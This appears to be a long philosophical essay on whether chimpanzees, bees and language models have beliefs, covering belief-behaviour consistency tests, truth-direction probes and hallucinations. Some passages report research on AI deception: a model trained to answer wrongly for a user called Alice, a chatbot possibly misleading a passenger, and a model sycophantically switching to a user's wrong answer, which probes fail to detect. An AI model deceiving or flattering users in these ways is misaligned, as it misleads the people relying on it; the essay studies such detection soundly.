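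In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and their colleagues published five experiments in *Science* on chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Utrecht University's *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational* describes the basic design. A chimpanzee faced two boxes, one of which held food. It got a clue about one box and chose, then got a clue about the other and could change its mind. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle when the experimenter shook the box was a weak one. Chimpanzees were much more likely to switch if their first clue was the weak one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, gives results for 15 animals in two such experiments. In each, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

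The most interesting experiment removed a reason without offering a new one. Twenty-two chimpanzees took part in two versions of it:

- A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't.
- A chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it, or a clear screen.

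The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the stone and the picture than after the leaf and the clear screen, and it made no difference whether the original clue was a sound or a sight. Across all five experiments, they followed the evidence in about 80% of cases, according to Briefly's *The evolution of rationality*. Engelmann told Scientific American, in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, that this is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who wasn't involved, agreed, but left open what the animals reflect on and whether they think in pictures.

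Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, are not convinced. They mainly criticize earlier research, such as an experiment in which dogs stopped following a person's pointing after the person had pointed to empty containers. The dogs may have concluded that the person was unreliable, but they may also have stopped associating that person's pointing with food. Ruling out the second explanation would require an animal to distrust the source the first time it encountered that source in a new setting. In a footnote, they make much the same objection to the *Science* study, where they think the new evidence overrides the old evidence rather than just undermining it.

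The chimpanzees' response to the leaf shows that they weren't simply put off when something inedible came out of a box. They seem to have worked out which object could have made the noise, but they could have done this without thinking about their own beliefs. A chimpanzee may conclude that the thing that rattled has gone when the stone comes out, and that it must still be there when the leaf comes out. These thoughts are about the box, and they would lead to exactly the choices that the chimpanzees made. *Animal Belief* (2000) argues that a believer must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and that only language makes this possible. The experiment can't refute the claim about language, because removing the stone also changed the world.

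A better test would measure what else the discovery affects. Version 3 of the announcer stops relying on the afternoon times once it identifies them as coming from the winter timetable. A chimpanzee that had just seen that a stone caused one box's rattle might look inside the next rattling box before choosing it. The chimpanzee would not yet have seen what that box held, so its caution would have to come from a changed view of rattles as evidence.

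*Nonverbal Rationality?* reports a test of roughly this kind with two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. One person always indicated the screen that hid the reward, and another was right only half the time. Both people then used a new gesture. If the children and animals had concluded that the second person was unreliable, they should have been warier of that person's gesture, but their responses to the two people didn't differ. Nobody would infer from this failure that two-year-olds have no beliefs, so it shouldn't be taken to show that dogs and pigs have none.

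### What bees believe

Carruthers requires much less than reflection. On his account, a creature has a mind if it has separate beliefs and desires that combine, according to their content, to produce its behavior. A digger wasp's nest building doesn't show that it has a mind in this sense. The wasp builds a tower with a bell on top to keep out parasites, but if someone drills a small hole in the finished tower, it builds a second tower and bell over the hole. Each step triggers the next, and nothing suggests that the wasp knows what the tower is for.

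Honeybees are more flexible. A bee that has found nectar 200 metres north of the hive can use that information to fly back there, to find its way home, and to decide whether to dance for the others. Carruthers sets out two of the inferences roughly as follows:

1. Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive. I am at the hive. I want nectar. So: fly 200 metres north.
2. Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive. I am at the nectar. I want to be at the hive. So: fly 200 metres south.

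The same belief leads to opposite flights because the bee wants different things and is in a different place each time. One could instead explain the flights by a separate mechanism for each task, but each mechanism would have to repeat the same calculations of distance and direction, which Carruthers finds wildly implausible. The philosopher Albert Newen proposes a somewhat similar criterion in Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020). Under this criterion, an animal with beliefs can combine the same information with different motives. For example, it can use the knowledge that there is food either to eat it or to hide it.

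Bees can also make a mistake that these inferences explain. Carruthers reports James Gould's finding that bees carried away from the hive in a dark box, and released where they can see no familiar landmark, fly in the direction that would have taken them from the hive to the food, as if they were still at the hive. When Gould released bees near a significant landmark, they flew straight to the food, though other scientists couldn't reproduce this result. An earthworm's response to poison involves no such mistake about where it is.

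Carruthers's most striking example is less secure. Gould trained bees to feed from a boat in the middle of a lake. When they danced for this food in the hive, no other bees flew out to it, as if they knew that flowers don't grow on lakes. If they did know this, they would be checking a report against what they know, much as Bennett's imagined bees did with their denials. But Margaret Wray and colleagues repeated the test in 2008 and found that bees don't reject dances that point to food on a lake. Carruthers's argument doesn't depend on this example, since it rests mainly on how bees combine information with different goals.

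Carruthers argues that an animal that makes only a few kinds of inference has a simple mind rather than none. He is answering critics who object that bees combine their information in only a few ways and may never, for instance, work out how far one possible nest site is from another. His view conflicts with Stich's requirement that beliefs be available for almost any inference, unless that availability comes in degrees. If it does, bees would have beliefs of a very limited kind, and rats would have somewhat richer ones. In one experiment that Carruthers describes, rats found food in both a dark room and a white room of a maze. The next day they received a shock in a different dark room. Back in the maze, they went straight to the white room, having combined what they had learned in two places.

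Alex could answer a question about colour, which no bee or rat can do. But the best evidence that he believed there was a nut under a cup would have been the same as for a rat, namely that he went to the cup when he wanted a nut and looked elsewhere if it was empty. His words would add to this evidence only if they were connected with such behaviour, as they were when he asked for a nut and refused a banana. Chimpanzees without any trained words change their minds when the evidence changes, so an animal can be sensitive to error without being able to speak correctly. It is harder to find an animal that has the words but lacks this sensitivity, because every animal that has learned to speak already had to find food, which requires responding to mistakes about where the food is.

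Davidson could accept all these experiments and still deny that any of the animals has a concept of error. The simpler explanations of the stone and the cups give him some support. But even the simplest of them describes a chimpanzee as taking food to be in one box and then in the other. If Davidson rejects that description as well, he needs another that predicts equally well which box the chimpanzee will choose after a stone, a leaf or a picture of an apple.

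## What language models say and choose

A language model starts with words, whereas an animal that learns words has already had to find food. The model's developers train a neural network, a program made of simple units joined by numerical weights, on text that often runs to trillions of words, according to Millière and Buckner. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" should get a high probability. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions.

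Developers then train the base model on sample conversations and on rankings of its answers, so that it tends to give answers people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn to write out reasoning before they answer. When a passenger types a question about ferries, a program runs the network, picks one of the likely next tokens, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. The choice of token usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

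### Rules that nobody wrote

Version 1's engineers wrote the rule that fills the gap in a sentence with a time. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, although its sentences mostly fit the rules of English. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues, drawing on Wittgenstein, that a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition. On this view, following a rule requires belonging to a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

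*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to how these models learn. Any finite set of past uses of "plus" fits quus as well as addition, so a model based only on past uses can't capture what "plus" means. But the woman who had never added a number above 56 also had only finitely many past uses to go on. If she means plus, she must have something more, such as a general way of adding, and a network might acquire that too.

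Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers go round like the hours on a clock. At first the network got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After much more training, it seems to have learned a general procedure that also worked for new sums, and to have lost the memorised answers. A sceptic would struggle to argue that the network was computing quus instead of addition, because there are only finitely many sums on a clock and someone could check them all.

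Other networks look less orderly. One that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello seems to rely on many narrow rules, some of which conflict. So a model might use a general procedure for one skill and a set of narrow rules for another, and we can't tell which it is using from correct answers alone.

A system can have a procedure without being guided by a rule. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) discusses simpler artificial agents that develop their own signals when rewarded for coordinating. It concludes that whether they follow a rule or merely conform to it depends on one's philosophical commitments. Sellars's term "pattern-governed behavior" seems safest for both these agents and language models, since a standard has shaped what they do whether or not they represent it. Unlike Sellars's clock, a chatbot also responds when a user objects. But if it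 gave way to every objection, including mistaken ones, it wouldn't be using them to check anything.

### Shanahan's argument

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot, which gives the same answer. She might naturally say that both knew the answer, but Shanahan doubts that "knew" means the same thing in both cases.

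Shanahan distinguishes the chatbot from the bare model inside it, which only predicts which words are likely to come next. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the likely words are "Neil Armstrong". After "Twinkle twinkle", they are "little star", and after a sentence about Frodo Baggins going home, "the Shire". The first answer is true because of something that happened on the Moon, the last is true only in a novel, and the nursery rhyme isn't true or false at all. Shanahan says that these differences don't show up in what the bare model does. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to complete a sentence about the country south of Rwanda is therefore different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, since one can also know which words come next in a nursery rhyme that states no fact.

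He concludes that the bare model "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking". It can't check its words against anything outside the text, and it has no other standard to apply, such as agreement with other speakers. He argues that a system can't have beliefs about the world unless it can update them on evidence from the world. The model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Bob, by contrast, can look at a map, ask someone or think it through when he has doubts about Burundi.

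A simple chatbot built on the model still lacks these abilities, but Shanahan allows that other additions might help. A system could consult reliable websites and correct its stored information. It could take in pictures, though he warns that it might then output "dog" because of a kennel in the background. It could control a robot, as in one system where a language model generates suggestions such as fetching a sponge, and a separate program checks whether there is one. He remains cautious about that robot because the model learned language from text alone and used it for very little.

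Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a next-token predictor could never have beliefs. He denies this in a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024). He says his subject is when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that it becomes more appropriate as a system gains senses and ways to act. He thinks the word's original use is in situations where, for example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person goes to look, finds out, and changes what they say and do.

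This requirement is closer to sensitivity to error than to Davidson's concept of error. Version 2 of the announcer meets it only slightly, whenever its sensor corrects the table. Since Shanahan treats appropriateness as a matter of degree, he can accept that and add that a single switch on a berth falls far short of looking into a pot. For the same reason, his argument against the bare model is much weaker against a chatbot that searches the web, reads photographs and runs programs to check its own answers.

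A related worry is that a language model can't revise its beliefs, because its training ends before anyone uses it and its weights stay fixed during a conversation. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to change a belief in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still respond to what is in the conversation. If a passenger tells it that the summer timetable has begun, it can use the new time for the rest of the exchange. It won't have this information in the next conversation, but people also forget things and still have beliefs.

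### Why a predictor might track the truth

Shanahan also claimed that the bare model's inner mechanisms, whatever they are, can't be sensitive to whether its words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think this is a mistake. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, a network trained only to predict accurately may predict better if it keeps track of what is true.

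Suppose the training text includes the logbooks of the Holm ferry. One entry says the ferry left at 9:25 and the crossing took fifty minutes, and the next words give the arrival time, 10:15. Over thousands of such entries, a network that calculates the arrival time will predict better than one that relies only on how common each time is in logbooks. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from how a model was trained that it only predicts tokens.

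But the best prediction isn't always true. In a comic novel, a boastful captain may claim to have reached Holm before he left, and a good predictor must expect this too. A common enough mistake may be the most likely continuation even in a serious book. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that in some situations there can be little pressure to form accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all. They therefore conclude only that it is largely an empirical question whether language models have beliefs. They also leave open whether the quantities a language model uses to predict text amount to a model of the world, or are even the sort of thing that can be true or false.

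The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tried to show that text alone can't supply such a connection. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. One islander then describes a catapult she has just invented. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't say anything useful about it, because it has never seen anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus could represent, but point out that scientists use patterns in what they can see to form hypotheses about what they can't. A clever enough octopus could do the same with messages. This answers the claim that text could never be enough, but it doesn't show that any particular model has formed such hypotheses.

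### Representing and acting

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models largely meet the conditions for representation set by theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's, partly because researchers have read a game's board position from a network's internal activity. On Millikan's kind of theory, training can play the role of evolution because it keeps the weights that reduce errors.

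They are less confident that models have beliefs, because beliefs must also combine with desires to produce action. Much of what people do today is writing, so a model that only writes text may still be acting. Their best evidence comes from coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs. A coding agent divides a large task into smaller ones, writes the code, tests it, and tries something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that it wants to satisfy the user and has beliefs about the state of the code. When a failed test changes what it does next, it is also doing something like looking into the pot.

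Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. The user sets the agent's goals, each session may start without any memory of earlier ones, and the agent's tendencies may be a patchwork left by different kinds of training. The first two don't seem very damaging. An employee's goals often come from her boss, and a man who can't form new long-term memories still believes there is a chair in front of him. The patchwork is more serious, because if a small change in wording makes the model pursue something different, no single set of beliefs and desires will explain what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs.

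### Do its words mean anything?

According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that answering a question makes sense only as the act of someone with beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that ChatGPT answers, we are also justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Cappelen and Dever's conclusion that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans".

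The word "answers" is a difficulty because people say that version 1 answers passengers' questions, though it only matches each question to a row in a table. If matching is enough for answering, answering doesn't require beliefs. If it isn't, we need more evidence that ChatGPT answers questions than the fact that people naturally say so. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* defends the view that chatbots' words have meaning, but agrees that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions.

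Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue for the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their premises are that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They naturally take her to be talking about the equipment, but most people would say that her statement is false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any sound could have meant something else under different conventions, and "boot" means one thing in Canada and can mean another in Britain, so the speaker's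 intention has to determine which convention applies.

Suppose a language model writes Sita's sentence, and someone asks it a hundred separate times how the bat got there. If half the answers are that the bat flew in and half are that a boy threw it, nothing seems to have settled what "bat" meant in the original sentence. If every answer is that the bat flew in, something in the model or the earlier text has at least partly settled the meaning, as Sita's intention does when she writes the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this still isn't an intention, but they would need a reason that doesn't assume language models can't have intentions.

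Others avoid the question by dropping the requirement. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things if the model belongs to a community whose words do. People can talk about Aristotle even if they know little about him, because the name has come down to them through a chain of speakers. This account is harder to apply to new names. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that models seem able to name things they have just made, such as parts of a picture built from typed characters, and no earlier speaker has used those names.

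This dispute doesn't settle whether language models have beliefs. Even if their output has meaning, they may not believe anything, since a printed timetable has meaning but no beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument can't show that models lack beliefs either, because one of its premises is that models lack the relevant attitudes.

### Sixteen questions and one number

Instead of asking what a model's words mean, one can ask whether its choices fit together. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested this with problems in which one thing is unknown and has only two possibilities. They used three kinds:

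- whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, given data from an American health survey
- whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players have secret roles and try to vote out the dangerous one
- which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result

They took 500 cases of each kind and asked nine language models 16 separate questions about each case. This gave 24,000 answers per model, minus a few they couldn't use. Three questions were about probability. One of these asked for a number, and the other two offered five options each. The other 13 questions asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to vote against the player, and the other 12 described the same four decisions in three ways. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above a third, offered a bet that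 won two points or lost one, or told to treat missing a werewolf as twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. Someone who only wants the best average result should act above the same probability in all three.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief, for instance that a player called Mara is the werewolf. For each decision, they assumed that

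logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z)

The left side is the logit of the probability that the model acts (a = 1), given z. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and negative below that. The value of z varies from case to case, while α and β are fixed for each question. Together, α and β determine the degree of belief at which the model is as likely to act as not. A larger β makes the probability of acting change more sharply around that point.

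Suppose two models are instructed to accuse Mara if the probability that she is the werewolf is above 20%. The first has α = 4.16 and β = 3, and the second has α = 0.69 and β = 0.5. If z is 40%, logit(z) is ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41. For the first model, the right side is 4.16 − 3 × 0.41, or about 2.94, which gives a 95% chance of accusing her.

| Degree of belief z | logit(z) | First model accuses Mara | Second model accuses Mara |
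|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 8% | 40% |
| 20% | −1.39 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 95% | 62% |

Both models have the right threshold, but only the first one's decisions tell us much about its degree of belief.

The formula is simple, and a higher z can only make the model more likely to act. This matters because if z could affect answers in any way, a single number could encode any behaviour, and finding one would mean nothing. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. In new cases, they worked out z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

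Smolin and Wilder measured success mainly by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, for example by giving a higher chance of an accusation to the case in which the model did accuse. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three areas, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more complicated curve did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also remained accurate when they tested the formula on an area, or a way of describing the decision, that they had left out when estimating it.

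For the best models, the answer to "How likely is it?" alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent in how they used their estimates, and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was described as a bet. The strongest models mostly didn't show this effect. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, but not as probabilities to which they apply the stated rule.

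This is good evidence that a capable model's answers to different wordings are related. It doesn't show that the answers are right, since a model that was sure every quiet player was a werewolf could be perfectly consistent. A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, and compared it with the threshold in each question, would do better than any of the nine models. An interpretationist can exclude the spreadsheet because its formula explains everything it does. We have no such formula for a language model, but the test doesn't measure that difference.

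Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief, and that models may form something like beliefs in a very different way from people. Wilder adds in a blog post that being predictable isn't enough for belief. The two researchers tested only single decisions, not long tasks, and they didn't test whether a model could find out that it had been wrong about Mara.

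### The network, the conversation or the character

If there is a belief about Mara, something must have it. The believer could be the network, which is the same in every conversation. It could also be the network together with one conversation, or a character the network is producing at the time.

Smolin and Wilder examined the first two possibilities with two of their models. For each of 30 cases in each area, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. So if one piece focuses on Mara's silence and another on her defence of a friend, the same network may give quite different probabilities. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after another, but not as well as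 answers that followed the same piece. The belief seems to come partly from the network and partly from the conversation.

If each session is a separate agent, as Goldstein suggests, two sessions that contradict each other are two agents disagreeing. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the opposite view, that all the sessions share a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. On that view, a model that contradicts itself may be saying something it doesn't believe.

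A model's answer may also reflect the character it is playing. Shanahan explains that early developers could make a base model converse by putting hidden text before the user's question, introducing a clever and knowledgeable AI agent. The model then continued the script. If it wrote "Burundi", that was what such a character would probably say. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) also suggests thinking of chatbots in terms of role play, and finds little reason to take what they say about their own consciousness at face value.

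Later training changes the character. Shanahan invents a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the country loves and half hates. A base model asked to complete "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to produce a compliment or an insult. After people have rewarded it for political neutrality, it may write "a well-known politician". It would be odd to say either that the network used to have two opinions of Frump and has given both up, or that it secretly still holds them.

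*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows why this is a practical problem. Testing a lie detector requires clear examples of lies, and identifying a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional situation, but then it may only be playing a deceptive character, without intending to mislead anyone. If developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it may have learned a reflex, like the port's rule that takes ten minutes off every announced time. Some prompts also appear to change what the model believes as well as what it says, so a statement that contradicts an earlier one may be honest.

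Suppose a chatbot tells one passenger that the Holm ferry leaves at 9:40. In another conversation, where the port's instructions say 9:25, it gives the passenger that time instead. It may have accepted the new time, be playing along with the port, or be misleading the passenger. Smith and colleagues recommend making small changes to the prompt and observing how the model's behaviour changes. For instance, a tester could let the chatbot book a taxi to the quay. If it says 9:25 but books the taxi for the 9:40 boat, it is using one time and giving the passenger another. If it books for 9:25, it may have accepted the new time, or it may be playing along in its bookings as well as its answers.

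We can wait for a human actor to finish the play, but a language model always produces text in some context, so we can't wait for it to stop performing and show what it really thinks. Whether this matters depends on the belief. In almost every conversation, a capable model treats Paris as the capital of France whatever character it is playing, unless the story requires something else, so it makes little difference whether we attribute the belief to the network or to the conversation. But the network had no information about the 9:25 departure until the port supplied it, so we can attribute that belief only to the conversation. If the port also has the chatbot talk like a pirate who is sure that there are sea monsters off Holm, that conviction belongs to the pirate, provided that the chatbot still tells a worried passenger that it's safe to board.

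## Whether language models track truth and notice error

A chatbot playing a pirate may say that there are sea monsters off Holm while its network internally marks the claim as false. Version 1 of the announcer has nothing in its table to mark a time as true or false. Researchers can look for such a mark in a language model because they can record every number the network calculates while it processes a sentence.

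### How a probe works

A network processes text in stages called layers. At each layer it gives every token a list of numbers, the token's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model made by Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's list is the one that can reflect the whole sentence. A probe is a small separate program that receives this list, but not the sentence, and estimates how likely the sentence is to be true. Researchers train a simple one as follows:

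1. Collect sentences known to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
2. Run each sentence through the network and record the last token's activations at one layer.
3. Have the probe multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, and convert the total t into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).
4. Adjust the weights until true sentences get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0.
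5. Test the probe on new sentences.

With only two activations, 2 and −1, and weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the weighted sum would be 1.3 and the probability 79%. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

Early probes often misclassified sentences containing the word "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on about 6,000 sentences. The rebuilt probes classified 81% to 83% of new scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the original scientific statements and on negated sentences about companies. These still classified only 53%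 to 60% of the negated scientific statements correctly. The probes had learned to detect something that matched truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a probe's ability to handle negated sentences depends heavily on which layer it reads. They scored a probe by how often it rates a true sentence above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it always rates the false sentence higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10 it scored about 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". By the middle of the network's 32 layers, a probe trained in the same way worked on both kinds of sentence. The choice of layer can't fully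 explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of their model. They also used a different model and more complicated probes.

In the same experiments, a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a certain country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Probes also did badly on sums with three operations, such as (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. Poulis and colleagues tested only small models and didn't check whether the models could answer these questions, so some of the failures may have occurred because the models couldn't answer them, not because the probes were flawed.

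### Five kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, which counts against each subject having its own unrelated marker. But "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is correct only according to a novel, counted as true in these tests, as did the boiling point of water. The probes may therefore be detecting something like whether a statement gives the right answer for its subject.

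The probes failed on lies told to please someone. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user claiming expertise had suggested a different answer. They counted a change to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55 at detecting these lies. A probe trained on all the material together did well on every kind, so a common direction exists. But training on one kind of statement doesn't reliably find it.

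Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that an inner state should meet before we treat it as something like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Ying and colleagues' probes make a good test case:

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is right on matters where we expect the model to have true beliefs | Scores above 0.95 on new statements of the kind used in training |
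| Coherence | It fits together across negations, combinations and rephrasings | No direct test |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | Good across the five kinds of truth, poor for lies that please a user |
| Use | The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, in producing its output | Small effects, and in the wrong direction for the general truth direction |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Ying and colleagues altered the activations of the smaller Llama model along a truth direction while it answered factual questions. They measured how much more probable the correct answer was than a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of material improved this ratio by about 5% on average, for example from 10:1 to about 10.5:1. The general direction reduced it by about 7%. So the general direction, which best meets the criterion of uniformity, doesn't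 seem to guide the model's answers, and the directions that do guide them work only for particular subjects.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe what stronger evidence of use would look like. In their example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers pushed its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommended a newspaper instead, a change in one state would have changed its recommendation in a way that makes sense. A wrong table entry spoils the announcer's advice in a similar way.

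### What changes during a conversation

A probe might just predict what the model is about to say. To rule this out, Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, included training examples that told the model to always answer "Yes", or always "No", whatever the truth. Their best probe's readings stayed stable when the model gave false answers under instruction. They then used their probes on several models that denied being sentient, and found no clear evidence that the models were lying.

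A truth direction can still change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day", and after a few exchanges false answers lay further along the direction than true ones. They then looked for a direction that would keep its meaning on opposite day. The one they found also reversed during conversations in which a chatbot came to describe itself as conscious or as a god, but only for questions about those topics. Basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. The reversal happened even when another model had written the conversation, but a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

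The conversation may have changed what the model takes to be true, or the direction may reflect what the character it is playing would say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) investigates this with follow-up questions. After the model has made a false claim, someone asks it a question whose answer should depend on whether it believes the claim, and a grader decides whether the reply fits the claim. In the pirate example, a tester could ask whether children may swim off Holm. Asking for advice can similarly help tell a slip from a mistaken belief.

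Activations clearly carry information that separates many true sentences from false ones, which is more than version 1's table does. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the network represents truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that in any set of sentences with agreed answers, the true ones also tend to be easy to check online and to match what most Westerners believe. To separate these properties, researchers need cases in which common opinion is wrong and the model has evidence against it. But they must also know the answers themselves and be sure that the model isn't just repeating experts instead of the general public.

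### Wrong answers despite the right information

Researchers often call a language model's false outputs "hallucinations", whatever their cause. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates wrong answers given when a model lacks the right answer from those given when it has the right answer. They found that the second kind was common across models and datasets, and that different models made these errors on different questions.

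To identify such an error, researchers have to show that the model had the right answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts the answer as accessible if the model gives it when someone rephrases the question or changes the settings, without adding hints. This standard is generous if one success is enough, because a model that guesses at random between two options has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes a stricter method, in which researchers select questions that a model repeatedly answers correctly, add ambiguous or distracting wording, and keep the cases where it then answers incorrectly. The model gives some of these wrong answers with high certainty, so certainty in a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacked the right one.

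*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) shows how large this second group can be. Models had to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists. Two further questions checked separately whether a model had the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. For one setting of Claude, the results imply roughly these figures per 1,000 questions:

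| Answers to the two check questions | Questions | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 763 | 145 |
| One or both wrong | 237 | 94 |

The model made errors in 40% of cases where it got at least one of the two check questions wrong, compared with 19% where it answered both correctly. But the cases with two correct answers accounted for about 61% of all its errors.

Some of these errors look like slips. Distracting wording may mislead a model much as a run of rhyming answers leads people to call the white of an egg the yolk. The errors about scientists fit less well, because nothing suggests that the model reached the right name and then wrote the other one. They seem closer to the error of the man who walks to the bakery on a Monday, although he knows it is closed on Mondays. He has failed to connect two of his beliefs, rather than slipped in carrying out his plan, and on the way he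 may believe that the bakery is open.

When a language model makes an error despite having the right information, the error may be a slip, a failure of reasoning, or even a temporary false belief, depending on what else it affects. A sceptic can also say that the model "has" the answer only as an encyclopedia does, since we know only that a different question would have produced it.

### Confidence and second thoughts

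If a model has the right answer and gives the wrong one, it might be able to notice the discrepancy. Asking it how sure it is is a poor test of this. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tested ten models on factual multiple-choice questions from five datasets. Before the models were trained to predict their own accuracy, their stated confidence had almost no correlation with whether they were right. The training substantially improved the correlation in all ten, and the researchers tested it on topics that the training hadn't covered.

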